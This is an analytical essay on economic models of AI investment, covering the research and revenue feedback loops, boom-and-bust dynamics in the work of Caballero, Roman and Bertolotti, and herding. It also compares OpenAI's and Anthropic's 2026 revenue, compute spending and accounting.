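The setting also cannot show what happens when AI falls short of expectations, because in every run the true ceiling is the highest one the planner considered possible. Anything the planner learns about the ceiling is therefore good news. Studying a shortfall would require a run in which AI stalls at 30 percent automation after investors had put even odds on its going further. The planner would then have little reason to train larger models and would cut chip purchases to what 30 percent automation could justify. Spending would drop once and stay lower. In the real world, a drop of that size would bankrupt chipmakers and cloud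 firms, and their lenders might then refuse to lend to sounder companies. The model would not capture these effects, because its planner has no creditors.

### Adding the economic loop to the research loop

Davidson and colleagues ask when feedback becomes strong enough for growth to accelerate, rather than which spending plan is best. Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. The model combines this technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which output pays for research.

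The loops overlap, so a model has to combine them. Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this framework, list everything that can accumulate, such as algorithms, compute and data. They then record the percentage by which the yearly addition to each stock rises when any one of the stocks is 1 percent larger. These percentages form a matrix, and its dominant eigenvalue measures the strength of the whole system. For one particular mix of percentage increases in the stocks, each yearly addition rises by the increase in its own stock multiplied by this eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is above 1, additions rise faster than the stocks they add to, and growth speeds up.

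In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors led to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. They find that this result holds despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

For AI, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the matrix to a sum of three loops. The sum must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. The notation e(Y, C) means the elasticity of output, Y, to capability, C, and other pairs are read the same way. A is the efficiency of existing algorithms and N is the yearly improvement in them. T is training compute, D is data, X is compute for experiments, and W is compute that runs AI researchers. The letter s stands for e(N, A), the direct effect of past progress on new progress, and the formula holds only if s is below 1. The last two columns show loop strengths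 calculated from invented elasticities, and differ only in how much output is assumed to respond to capability.

| Loop | Route | Strength | If e(Y, C) = 0.8 | If e(Y, C) = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Better algorithms make AI more capable, and capable AI finds better algorithms | e(N, C) × e(C, A) ÷ (1 − s) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Training | Capability raises output, which buys training compute and data | e(Y, C) × [e(C, T) + e(C, D)] | 0.40 | 0.20 |
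| Experiments | Output buys compute for experiments and AI researchers, who improve the algorithms | e(Y, C) × e(C, A) × [e(N, X) + e(N, W)] ÷ (1 − s) | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | 1.12 | 0.76 |

If customers pay half as much for each gain in capability, the research loop is unchanged but the total falls below 1. Progress then no longer accelerates on its own, and its pace depends on outside inputs such as the number of human researchers. Progress doesn't reverse, because researchers don't forget algorithms, and lower output in these equations adds less to the stock of compute but doesn't shrink it. A lasting fall in what capability earns therefore slows growth, and the condition contains no mechanism that could turn the slowdown into an AI winter.

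If output means one AI firm's revenue instead of GDP, the formula works as long as the firm can grow without pushing up the price of chips. That assumption is reasonable for a small developer but not for the whole industry. Cunningham and colleagues also mention a broader reading, in which Y is the firm's entire budget, including money it raises from investors. Then e(Y, C) measures how much extra budget a better model brings in from any source, and it could fall suddenly if investors lost interest, even if every customer kept paying.

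The paper uses real figures only for the research loop. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. With their elasticity of 6.5 from the worked example, the loop sustains acceleration only if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

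Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9 percent per point. They base this on a survey in which engineers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They assume that the benefit was close to zero in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and sixteen successive gains of 9 percent multiply to about four. They think the engineers overstated the benefit, which would make the true gain even lower, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

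The 15 percent threshold depends heavily on the estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown. If it has grown tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the paper, and research effort has grown threefold a year as before, the threshold drops to about 7 percent and the research loop would already be strong enough. With the lowest estimate, 1.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 42 percent.

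None of this measures how strongly revenue feeds back into capability. Cunningham and colleagues leave that to future work and list five more elasticities to estimate, including the response of output to capability. They found little evidence for whole economies. In one survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

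Still, their figures allow a crude guess for AI firms. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective training compute has grown 12- to 15-fold a year. Revenue has grown threefold a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, 1 percent more effective compute brings in a little over 0.4 percent more revenue. If spending grows in proportion to revenue, 0.4 is also roughly the strength of the training loop, leaving data aside. The true figure could be lower, since larger sales teams and growing public familiarity must have brought in some customers.

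With the 9 percent estimate, the research loop has a strength of a little under 0.6. Adding the training loop brings the total to about 1, before counting the experiments loop. These inputs are too rough to show which side of the threshold the industry is on, but they suggest that revenue could supply a large part of the feedback. A lasting revenue shortfall might therefore determine whether AI progress speeds up or merely continues.

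### A bad year for an investor who looks ahead

Suppose a data centre costs 150 to build, and an investor expects it to earn 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 over its first five years. Discounted at 10 percent a year, these earnings are worth about 210 today. Just before construction starts, the investor learns that the first year will bring in 5 instead of 10. Whether the project goes ahead depends on what the investor concludes about later years. If they are unaffected, the project is still worth about 205 and the investor builds it. If the investor concludes that every year will bring in half as much, the project is worth about 105 and the investor cancels it.

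An investor with foresight therefore cares about weak revenue mostly for what it implies about later years. The planner in *GATE* can always tell a delay from a permanent loss, and would hardly change course after a delay. In the worked example's terms, θ, the response of spending growth to a revenue miss, would be close to zero. The planner expects low current revenue because investment in *GATE* runs far ahead of AI's output from the start.

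Spending can drop suddenly despite foresight. Good evidence that AI had hit a ceiling would lead the planner to cut at once, even in a year of record revenue. In the models of economic loops by Davidson and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues, spending follows output, so it would fall only after output did.

Real investors watch one another as they guess whether a bad year is a delay or a permanent loss. *GATE* has a single planner, so it cannot show a panic in which investors sell because others are selling. It also has no interest rates, so loans cannot become more expensive. *GATE* lists the absence of prices, market structure and competition between AI firms among its main limitations, and warns that a planner may give a misleading picture of how fast AI advances when rival companies make the decisions. Epoch AI adds that the results are conditional forecasts, more reliable for broad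 patterns than for quantities, and that the software that solves the model can go wrong at some settings.

How much the model's missing parts matter depends on how closely real markets would match the planner's choices. Golub points out that, apart from research benefits that spill over to others, a market would reach the same result as the planner if it were sufficiently complete, meaning that people could trade or insure against every important contingency. He wanted later versions to include wedges, which are taxes, subsidies or other distortions that push investment away from the planner's choice. Some wedges could raise investment. For example, in a market where the winner takes nearly everything, firms may overinvest for a while to strengthen their claim on future monopoly profits, and they might keep spending after a shortfall for longer than a planner would.

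Credit has the opposite effect. Suppose the investor in the data centre borrowed the money and owes 8 at the end of the first year, but revenue is only 5. The project is still worth far more than it cost, and in a complete market someone would lend the other 3 against its large future earnings. If no lender expects those earnings, the investor defaults on the loan even though the investment is good.

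## Models in which an investment boom collapses

Whether a data centre is worth building can depend on how many others get built, so investors have to forecast each other's decisions as well as how the technology will develop. A boom can end because investors change their forecasts of what others will do, or because they build more than customers will buy. In some models, spending falls only after revenue falls short of expectations, while in others it collapses even though every customer pays as expected.

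### A boom that depends on shared confidence

*Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, by the MIT economist Caballero (2026), models an economy that can settle at a low or a high level of capital, depending on what investors believe. Caballero circulated this version in February 2026 and later changed an important part of the argument.

The model relies on Tobin's q, which is the market value of existing capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If investors would pay $12 billion for a data centre that costs $10 billion to build, q is 1.2, and building another one is profitable. The capital stock, K, therefore grows faster when q is higher:

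Growth rate of K = ψ × ln(q) − δ

Caballero sets δ, the depreciation rate, at 5 percent a year and ψ, which measures how strongly investment responds to prices, at 3. At these values capital grows by about 24 percent a year if q is 1.1 and shrinks by about 20 percent a year if q is 0.95. It stays constant if q is about 1.017, because investment then replaces only what wears out.

The price of capital also has to give its owners the going interest rate, R:

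Growth rate of q + r(K) ÷ q − δ = R

The term r(K) is what one unit of capital earns in a year. Owners collect these earnings, lose a little to depreciation, and gain if the price of capital rises.

Normally r(K) falls as capital accumulates, because a worker who already has plenty of equipment gains little from more. In this model, AI capital does workers' tasks, so a growing firm can split its investment between ordinary equipment and AI and keep the ratio of equipment to labour, human and AI, constant. While it does so, r(K) stays constant too. This flat stretch begins once there is enough capital for AI to be worth using, and ends when AI reaches a limit set by data, compute or what organisations can absorb. Before and after that, r(K) falls as usual.

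AI also reduces workers' share of output, from 67 percent to 46 percent in the calibration, because the income from AI capital goes to its owners. The owners spend a smaller fraction of their wealth as they get richer, and their extra saving lowers the interest rate. Investors are then willing to hold capital that earns less.

As capital builds up, its earnings fall, level off and fall again, while the earnings that investors require fall throughout. The two are equal at three levels of capital, which are the economy's steady states.

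| Capital stock | Use of AI | After a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.224 | None | The economy returns to this level |
| 0.384 | Partial | The economy moves further away |
| 0.790 | At its limit | The economy returns to this level |

The figures cover all the capital in the economy, in arbitrary units. The high state has about three and a half times as much capital as the low one. The middle state is unstable. If capital is slightly above 0.384, it earns more than investors require and they add to it, but if it is slightly below, they let it run down.

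The two upper figures come from a simplified rule for how owners save. Under the exact rule in Caballero's appendix, they are about 0.48 and 0.66, and the interest rate falls from 1.4 percent in the low state to 0.6 percent in the high one.

Three steady states exist only if AI's flat return lies in the narrow range between 0.056 and 0.062 per unit of capital. These limits are the earnings investors require where the flat stretch ends and where it begins, respectively. The flat return is 0.058. The economy would have no low state if the return were above this range, and no high state if it were below. By the same formulas, the high state would also disappear if each unit of AI capital replaced about 5 percent less labour.

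### How the boom turns into a crash

Suppose the economy is in the low state and investors come to believe it is heading for the high one. They bid up q at once, because lower future interest rates would make capital more valuable. The higher q speeds up investment, firms adopt AI, and the owners of capital grow richer and save more. Interest rates eventually fall, as investors had expected, and q drifts back to 1.017.

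This works only if investment responds moderately to prices. If it responded very strongly, firms would build so quickly that q could not stay high for long, and investors would expect few capital gains. If it hardly responded, q would have to rise to an implausible level to set off a boom.

In Caballero's account, bad news about AI's capabilities, a financial shock or a change of mood could weaken confidence partway through the boom. If investors then start to expect a return to the low state, q drops at once to a price consistent with that expectation. Firms stop replacing capital as fast as it wears out, and the economy slides back to 0.224. The pessimism is self-fulfilling because investors' selling stops the capital accumulation that would have lowered interest rates.

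A crash can happen without disappointing revenue beforehand or afterwards from each unit of capital. If it comes during the flat stretch, each unit earns as much the day after as the day before, and its earnings stay level and then rise as the capital stock shrinks. The accounts of a typical data centre would show no shortfall. The industry's total revenue falls later, because it has fewer data centres.

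The worked example assumed that financiers could be nervous. In Caballero's model, they react strongly because each investor is right to sell if the others are selling.

The decline would be slow at these settings. If firms bought nothing new, a capital stock that loses 5 percent a year would take about 14 years to halve. That rate may be realistic for buildings and power lines, but *GATE* assumes 30 percent for chips, which would halve the stock in about two years.

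Caballero calls the paper a "possibility argument". The model shows that optimism could sustain a boom like this and that a loss of confidence could end it, but it gives no probability for either. Caballero also does not suggest that prices in 2026 fully fit a model with rational investors.

### Optimism that has to last long enough

In the February version of Caballero's paper, investors could foresee the high state correctly and price capital accordingly. In the abstract of the May version, Caballero still described such booms as rational but fragile. By June, he concluded that no rational path leads from the low state to the high one. A high price today depends on returns at every later date, and an economy that starts with so little capital cannot deliver them all. The June version uses the exact saving rule instead of the simplified one, which may explain part of the change.

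The high state still exists in the revised model, but the economy can get there only if investors overvalue capital for a while. They believe that capital pays an extra return, x, which it does not in fact pay. Each year without the extra return leads them to lower their estimate:

x after t years = x at the start ÷ (1 + h × t)

The constant h measures how quickly investors learn. Meanwhile the boom adds capital, and the more capital there is, the less optimism it takes to keep the economy moving toward the high state. Past a certain level of capital, it takes none. The boom succeeds if investors stay optimistic enough until capital reaches that level.

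In a simplified example with invented numbers, the boom requires investors to expect an extra return of 3 percentage points at the start, and this requirement falls steadily to zero over eight years. Investors who start at 4 points and learn slowly, with h at 0.25, still expect 2 points in year 4, when the boom requires 1.5, and they stay above the requirement throughout. Investors who start at 8 points but learn quickly, with h at 2, expect only 1.6 points by year 2, when the boom requires 2.25, so the boom collapses even though they started out twice as optimistic.

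Valuations fall whether the boom succeeds or fails. After a successful boom they decline gradually and the capital stays in use, but after a failed one they drop suddenly and the economy returns to the low state. Caballero kept this argument in the July version, and in the paper's National Bureau of Economic Research abstract the outcome likewise depends on both how large the optimism is and how long it lasts.

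Disappointing returns play a much larger role in the revision. Investors lose their optimism because capital earns less than they expected, which is close to a revenue shortfall. The same disappointment would do far less damage in year 9 of the invented case than in year 2, because by year 9 the high state no longer depends on optimism.

Investment in the model responds immediately to share prices. In practice, companies might have to keep investing after share prices fell because of contracts they had already signed. That could raise the capital stock past the level at which it can sustain itself, but only if the companies had the money to honour the contracts.

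The model has no long-run growth trend, so neither ending is a temporary dip followed by renewed growth. Even in the high state, where a successful boom ends, investment only replaces worn-out capital and spending no longer grows.

### Building more than customers will buy

In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti model supply, demand and investment with fixed rules that don't depend on investors' beliefs. Booms and busts arise in the model because investment takes time to become supply.

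- Change in supply = b × investment − d × supply
- Change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand ÷ u) − α × supply × demand
- Change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

Demand here means unmet wants. The term α × supply × demand is the amount customers buy, so it uses up demand and attracts new investment.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Rate at which investment adds to supply | 0.025 |
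| d | Rate at which supply wears out | 0.05 |
| r | Rate at which demand renews itself | 0.01 |
| u | Ceiling on demand | 100 |
| α (alpha) | Rate at which supply meets demand and sales draw in investment | 0.005 |
| c | Rate at which investment falls away without new sales | 0.05 |

At these values the market has an equilibrium with demand at 20, supply at 1.6 and investment at 3.2. Customers then buy 0.16 per unit of time, and new demand arises at the same rate.

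Suppose a burst of investment has raised supply to 3. Sales jump to 0.3 and investment rises with them, so business looks excellent. But demand is still renewing by only 0.16, so it begins to shrink. When it has shrunk enough to reduce sales, the investment made at the peak is still adding to supply. Sales keep falling, and investment falls with them, until enough supply has worn out for demand to recover.

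Whether such swings die away depends on α. Below 0.001, sales attract too little investment to sustain any supply. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market settles down after a disturbance. Above about 0.005, booms and busts recur indefinitely without any outside shock. The baseline value is almost exactly at this upper threshold.

The threshold formula also has u in the denominator, so a larger potential market is less stable. If the ceiling on demand were five times as high, cycles would begin at an α of about 0.001. In a larger market, a boom can grow further before demand runs short, and it then leaves more surplus supply.

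### Linked technologies and irregular cycles

Technologies also create demand for one another, as AI models do for chips and chips do for power equipment. To capture this, Roman and Bertolotti give each technology its own supply, demand and investment, and link it to several others. The ceiling on demand for a technology now rises whenever the combined demand for its neighbours exceeds its own:

Change in u = σ × (demand for neighbouring technologies − own demand), or zero if this is negative

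When α and σ are both 0.001, the network settles down. If σ rises to 0.005, the network goes through irregular booms and busts, even though α is only a fifth of the level at which a single technology starts to cycle. The rising ceiling probably explains much of this, since it keeps lowering the threshold. Networks in which a few technologies have very many links become unstable sooner.

These cycles are chaotic, meaning tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Roman and Bertolotti compare runs whose initial demand differs by 0.01. The gap between them doubles roughly every 700 units of time, so even someone who knew the equations could not predict when a distant bust would come.

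In the simulations, the chaotic phase eventually ends in a collapse in which demand falls to zero. Under the model's equations, however, demand cannot stay at zero. Without sales, investment and then supply fade, and any remaining demand, however small, starts to grow again by about 1 percent per unit of time. The simulated collapse must therefore be either a by-product of the numerical method or a very long trough, which would still count as an AI winter if it lasted long enough.

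The model cannot be used to estimate how many years such a trough would last, because Roman and Bertolotti chose its parameters to display typical behaviour, not to fit an industry, and its unit of time could be a week or a year. They compare the boom-and-bust pattern with data on 6.1 million sales of NFTs, which are tradable digital certificates of ownership, made between 2017 and 2021. The simulated curves and the NFT data both show sharp spikes and slumps, but the resemblance is only visual. NFTs are also a poor stand-in for AI because buyers wanted them largely for resale, whereas a new AI model can do work that the old one could not, which gives customers a reason to return after a slump. Roman and Bertolotti conclude only that another AI winter is plausible.

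### Investors who learn from one another

Investors may also make the same mistake because each treats the others' spending as evidence. In *Herding through booms and busts*, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023) show that this can produce an entire boom and bust even if everyone reasons correctly from what they know.

Entrepreneurs in the model choose between an old technology and a new one. The new technology earns the same as the old one until it matures, when it proves to be permanently good or bad. In the calibration, a good technology is about 10 percent more productive than the old one, and a bad technology is about 9 percent less productive. Ignoring differences in equipment costs, an entrepreneur should adopt the new technology if it has at least a 47 percent chance of being good.

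Each entrepreneur starts with a private impression of the technology. Some errors in these impressions are individual and average out, but others are shared, perhaps because everyone saw the same overly favorable benchmark result. Entrepreneurs then see how many others adopt the technology. That number is only a rough guide because 15 percent of entrepreneurs choose at random.

A boom that collapses starts with a false positive, a bad technology that looks good because of the common error. In the calibration, entrepreneurs initially put a 20 percent chance on the technology being good, 15 percent on it being a false positive, and 65 percent on it being bad and looking bad. If surprisingly many people adopt it, entrepreneurs can nearly rule out the last case. The chance that the technology is good then rises to 20 out of 35, or about 57 percent, and more entrepreneurs join in. They do so even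 though they have learned nothing that distinguishes a good technology from a false positive.

Evidence on whether the technology is good comes in slowly, because a false positive attracts only slightly fewer adopters than a good technology would. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the number of adopters seen in each later period is 1.25 times as likely with a false positive as with a good technology. The chance that the technology is good then falls to 52 percent after one period and 46 percent after two. Entrepreneurs then stop adopting it, because adoption requires a chance of at least 47 percent. In the full model, entrepreneurs have different private impressions, and the most doubtful stop adopting first. The others learn more once this happens, which is why a slow boom can end in a sudden crash.

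A boom can last much longer if nearly everyone joins it. Adoption then looks about the same whether the technology is good or bad, so investors learn little about the technology from watching others adopt it. Economists call this an information cascade. If every large cloud company were building data centres mainly because its rivals were, another company's decision to build would be weak evidence that AI will be profitable.

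Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel calibrate their model using the dot-com boom of 1995 to 2001. Among other things, they use the spread of professional forecasts of economic growth to estimate how much private information differed. In the simulation, total output falls by about 2 percent from peak to trough, compared with about 3 percent in the data. But adoption collapses after only about five quarters, whereas the period they set out to explain lasted 22 quarters.

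In this model, 15 percent of new technologies would go through such a cycle, far more than in older herding models. This figure should not be treated as a forecast for AI, because it is just the assumed probability of a false positive.

### Whether revenue has to disappoint first

| Model | What ends the boom | Must revenue disappoint first? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caballero, February | Investors stop expecting the high-capital state | No | Capital shrinks to its low level |
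| Caballero, June | Optimism fades before there is enough capital | Yes, compared with expectations | Capital shrinks to its low level |
| *Toward a new AI winter?* | Supply outruns demand | Yes, sales fall | Another boom, or a very long trough |
| Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel | Fewer investors join than a good technology would attract | No | Investors abandon the technology |

Healthy revenue is therefore weaker protection against a crash than it may seem. Under the February mechanism, or under herding, AI companies could report good results right up to the crash. In the herding simulation, entrepreneurs change their minds only because of how many others have joined. The new technology never matures, so nobody receives a disappointing profit from it.

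Herding may be less likely in AI than in that simulation, where public information is poor. AI developers already have paying customers, and investors can follow their revenue, usage and benchmark scores. This information would expose a false positive sooner. It would also make revenue more important, since a weak quarter could change many investors' minds at once.

However, published figures can mislead everyone in the same way, as OpenAI's annualized revenue did before the correction of October 2026. A mistake in a number that many people rely on is the kind of common error that Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel have in mind.

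An observer could try to distinguish these mechanisms by watching what happens first. If AI companies had overbuilt, machines would stand idle or rental prices would drop before investment fell. If investors had lost confidence in one another, share prices and new orders would fall while existing machines stayed in use. The two could easily occur together, because idle machines at one company may frighten investors in the others.

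All of these collapses happen without debt. In Caballero's model, investors own their capital outright, and Roman and Bertolotti's model has no lenders. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel note that adding debt and bankruptcy could make the recession in their model deeper.

### Better AI during the bust

A slump might end early if AI systems kept improving on a smaller budget and the improvements brought customers back. None of these models can be used to test that possibility, because none includes capability gains that continue through the slump.

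In Caballero's model, each unit of AI capital replaces a fixed amount of labour, and the limit on how much AI the economy can use is also fixed. The economy gets more out of AI only by accumulating more capital. When capital shrinks, nothing else improves to make up for it.

Roman and Bertolotti's equations contain no measure of what a technology can do. The closest thing to progress is a ceiling on demand that never falls, even in a bust. The ceiling rises only when people want related technologies, so it stops rising when demand collapses everywhere. A higher ceiling also makes the next boom and bust larger, whereas a better AI model could help an industry recover by giving existing customers more for their money.

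In the herding model, the quality of the technology is fixed before the first entrepreneur invests, so a technology that investors discover to be bad can never recover. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel interpret information technology's low value in the calibration as a sign that the economy was not ready for it in 2001, rather than that it was useless. Firms still had to change their habits, train staff and build infrastructure. Those obstacles can shrink over time. If the model allowed for this, investors could be right to abandon a technology and still have good reason to return later.

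Caballero's February formulas give a rough estimate of how much AI would have to improve to lift the economy out of the low state. Suppose the crash has returned the economy to that state. If AI then improved until each unit of AI capital replaced about 19 percent more labour than before, firms would find AI worth using even with so little capital. The low state would no longer exist, and investment would recover without a new wave of optimism.

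At an improvement of 5 percent a year, this would take between three and four years, and the downturn would be fairly short. At 1 percent a year, it would take more than 17 years. Algorithms have recently improved much faster than either rate, but an algorithm that needs half the compute does not necessarily replace twice as much labour. Researchers would also have to make these improvements just after their budgets had collapsed.

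## What company accounts show about revenue and compute commitments

In the crash models, investors have to guess how much customers will pay for a new technology. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, now give investors actual figures. These help show whether better AI models bring in more revenue, and whether that revenue covers the cost of the compute that companies buy in expectation of it.

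### Revenue and compute at OpenAI

Friar measures OpenAI's compute in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power. The last column below divides revenue by compute.

| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 | Over $20 billion | At least $10.5 billion |

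The ratio hardly changed in three years. That fits Friar's view that compute limited sales, but it would also fit if OpenAI ordered machines to match expected demand. Because it had to order well in advance, the second explanation requires good sales forecasts, which are quite possible over three years. Better models or a surge of investment could also have raised both revenue and compute.

Telling these explanations apart would require a change in compute that was unrelated to demand. Suppose a late grid connection left a developer with half the machines it had ordered. If its sales then fell behind its rivals', a shortage of compute was limiting them, but if they kept pace, the company had spare capacity.

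At Anthropic, the link between compute and revenue has been much looser. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company brought in less than 70 cents of revenue for each dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025, and $2.08 two quarters later. Revenue can grow faster than compute because a developer can serve more customers with the same compute, either by running its models more efficiently or by taking machines away from research.

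Even so, Anthropic seems to have run short of compute by the summer of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's share-offering documents, which attribute $5.0 billion of third-quarter costs to compute rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year ones. A company with idle machines would have no reason to pay those prices. The short-term rentals made up about half of its compute bill for the quarter, which *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) gives as $9.9 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.72.

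### Ordering compute for customers who have not arrived

In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described how a developer decides how much compute to order. Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood at roughly $10 billion. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so the company had to choose its compute for 2027 before it knew its revenue for 2026.

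If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A developer that expected this could order $1 trillion of compute per year starting at the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. Amodei said that if revenue were instead $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

Whether that is true depends on how fast revenue grows from here. If it is still growing tenfold a year, it rises from $800 billion to $1 trillion in about five weeks, and the company has to cover a shortfall of only about $10 billion. If growth stops at $800 billion, the company is short by $200 billion every year, or $1 trillion over the whole contract. The 20 percent miss is ruinous only in the second case, but nobody can be sure which case applies when the bill arrives.

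A company would find it harder to survive in Amodei's other examples. The table covers a hypothetical company that starts with $10 billion in revenue and orders compute costing as much as the revenue it expects two years later. Its revenue arrives one year late but keeps growing at the expected rate.

| Expected growth | Yearly compute bill | Revenue when the bill starts | Share of the bill covered | Cash needed until revenue catches up |
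|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10% | About $610 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $50 billion | 20% | About $125 billion |
| Threefold a year | $90 billion | $30 billion | 33% | About $35 billion |

Because the industry is growing fast, even a short delay means a large loss of revenue for the company. This is the same relationship as in the worked example, where a given loss of revenue amounted to only a short delay.

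A company can also be wrong about the growth rate. If it orders compute for tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold, revenue after two years is $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. A shorter commitment lag limits the damage. If the company had been able to order only one year ahead, the same mistake would have left it with half the revenue it needed.

Amodei was fairly confident that AI systems as capable as Nobel laureates would exist within a few years, but much less sure when customers would pay trillions of dollars for them. Hospitals, banks and other large organisations need time for security checks, legal approval and rebuilding their old software. He guessed that the delay would be one or two years after the systems appeared, and said it could be as long as five, though he doubted it. A five-year delay would outlast the five-year contract.

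For this reason Anthropic bought less compute than tenfold growth would have required, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. Patel objected that someone who really expected such powerful systems within a few years should buy as much as possible, particularly if competitors were doing so. Amodei replied that the extra gain was not worth the risk of bankruptcy before the revenue came.

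According to Amodei, profits and losses in the AI industry result mostly from errors in forecasting demand. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute, planning to use half for customers and half for research. The customers' half brings in $150 billion, so the company makes $50 billion. If customers use only $30 billion worth of compute, revenue drops to $90 billion and the company loses $10 billion. But its researchers can use the compute that customers don't. A revenue shortfall would therefore leave a developer with more compute for research until its contracts expire or it runs out of money.

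### Comparing the two companies' accounts

Anthropic counts sales made through cloud companies in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an AI model, and the cloud company keeps $30 and passes on $70. Anthropic would report $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, while OpenAI might report only $70 of revenue. The profit is the same either way, but Anthropic's method makes a company look bigger.

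The difference is large for these two companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) compares two figures for OpenAI's annualized revenue in September 2026, $50 billion and about $70 billion. The larger figure is more comparable to Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which comes to $68 billion a year. Measured the same way, the two companies were much closer in size than their headline figures suggest, though Anthropic's sales were growing, so its September pace was probably above its quarterly average.

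Annualized revenue is not the same as revenue already earned. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, which would be $40 billion over a year, but the company reported annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of that quarter. Growth during the quarter must explain part of the gap. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure also combines income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. That projection will be too high if customers cut back.

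Losses also need careful reading, because measures of profit and loss can differ widely for the same company and period. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $0.7 billion, an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, and $3.9 billion of cash from its operations. Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are debt that converts into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it owed the noteholders, and accountants record that increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. The adjusted profit excludes this loss, as well as non-cash charitable gifts and pay in the form of shares.

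This is the closest comparison for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's adjusted result is calculated from its 15 percent margin.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | About +$2.5 billion |
| Operating result | −$13.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |
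| Sales through cloud partners | Own share only, for some | Counted in full |

OpenAI's two loss figures differ by $2.6 billion because the adjusted one excludes pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cautions that an operating loss is not the same as cash going out. Even on the adjusted measure, OpenAI spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter.

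Differences in how the companies count partner sales could not explain a gap that wide, because the method changes revenue and costs by equal amounts. OpenAI depends on investors to pay its bills, while Anthropic, for now, mostly does not. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Its lower dependence on investors is recent, as it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*).

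A developer can make a large loss even if it sells its product for more than it costs to provide. In another of Amodei's simplified examples, a model costs $1 billion to train, then earns $4 billion while costing $1 billion to run, a profit of $2 billion. In the same year, the company spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses money overall. Training less could make such a company profitable, but Patel said its margins would last only a couple of months, until a competitor had a better model. If he is right, a developer in trouble can't save itself by cutting research, because much of the investment that looks optional is necessary to stay in business.

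### Better models, and revenue that rises or doesn't

The third quarter of 2026 looked like good evidence that more capable models bring in more revenue. OpenAI's quarterly revenue growth rose from 18 percent to almost 50 percent, which The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed to competitive new models, steep price cuts and a push into agents, AI systems that carry out work for customers. Anthropic's growth fell from 144 percent to 47 percent in the same quarter. Mowshowitz attributed the fall to models that customers found weaker in practice than OpenAI's, restrictions on how customers' data was handled, and possibly a seasonal lull.

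This pattern fits a contest over *relative* capability. Anthropic's models did not get worse between spring and autumn, but customers could compare them with something new. For the feedback loop as a whole, the two companies' total revenue matters more than which one is ahead. Their combined revenue grew by about 75 percent in the second quarter and 48 percent in the third, so growth slowed despite OpenAI's better quarter. The total mixes two accounting methods, which probably affects its size more than its growth rate.

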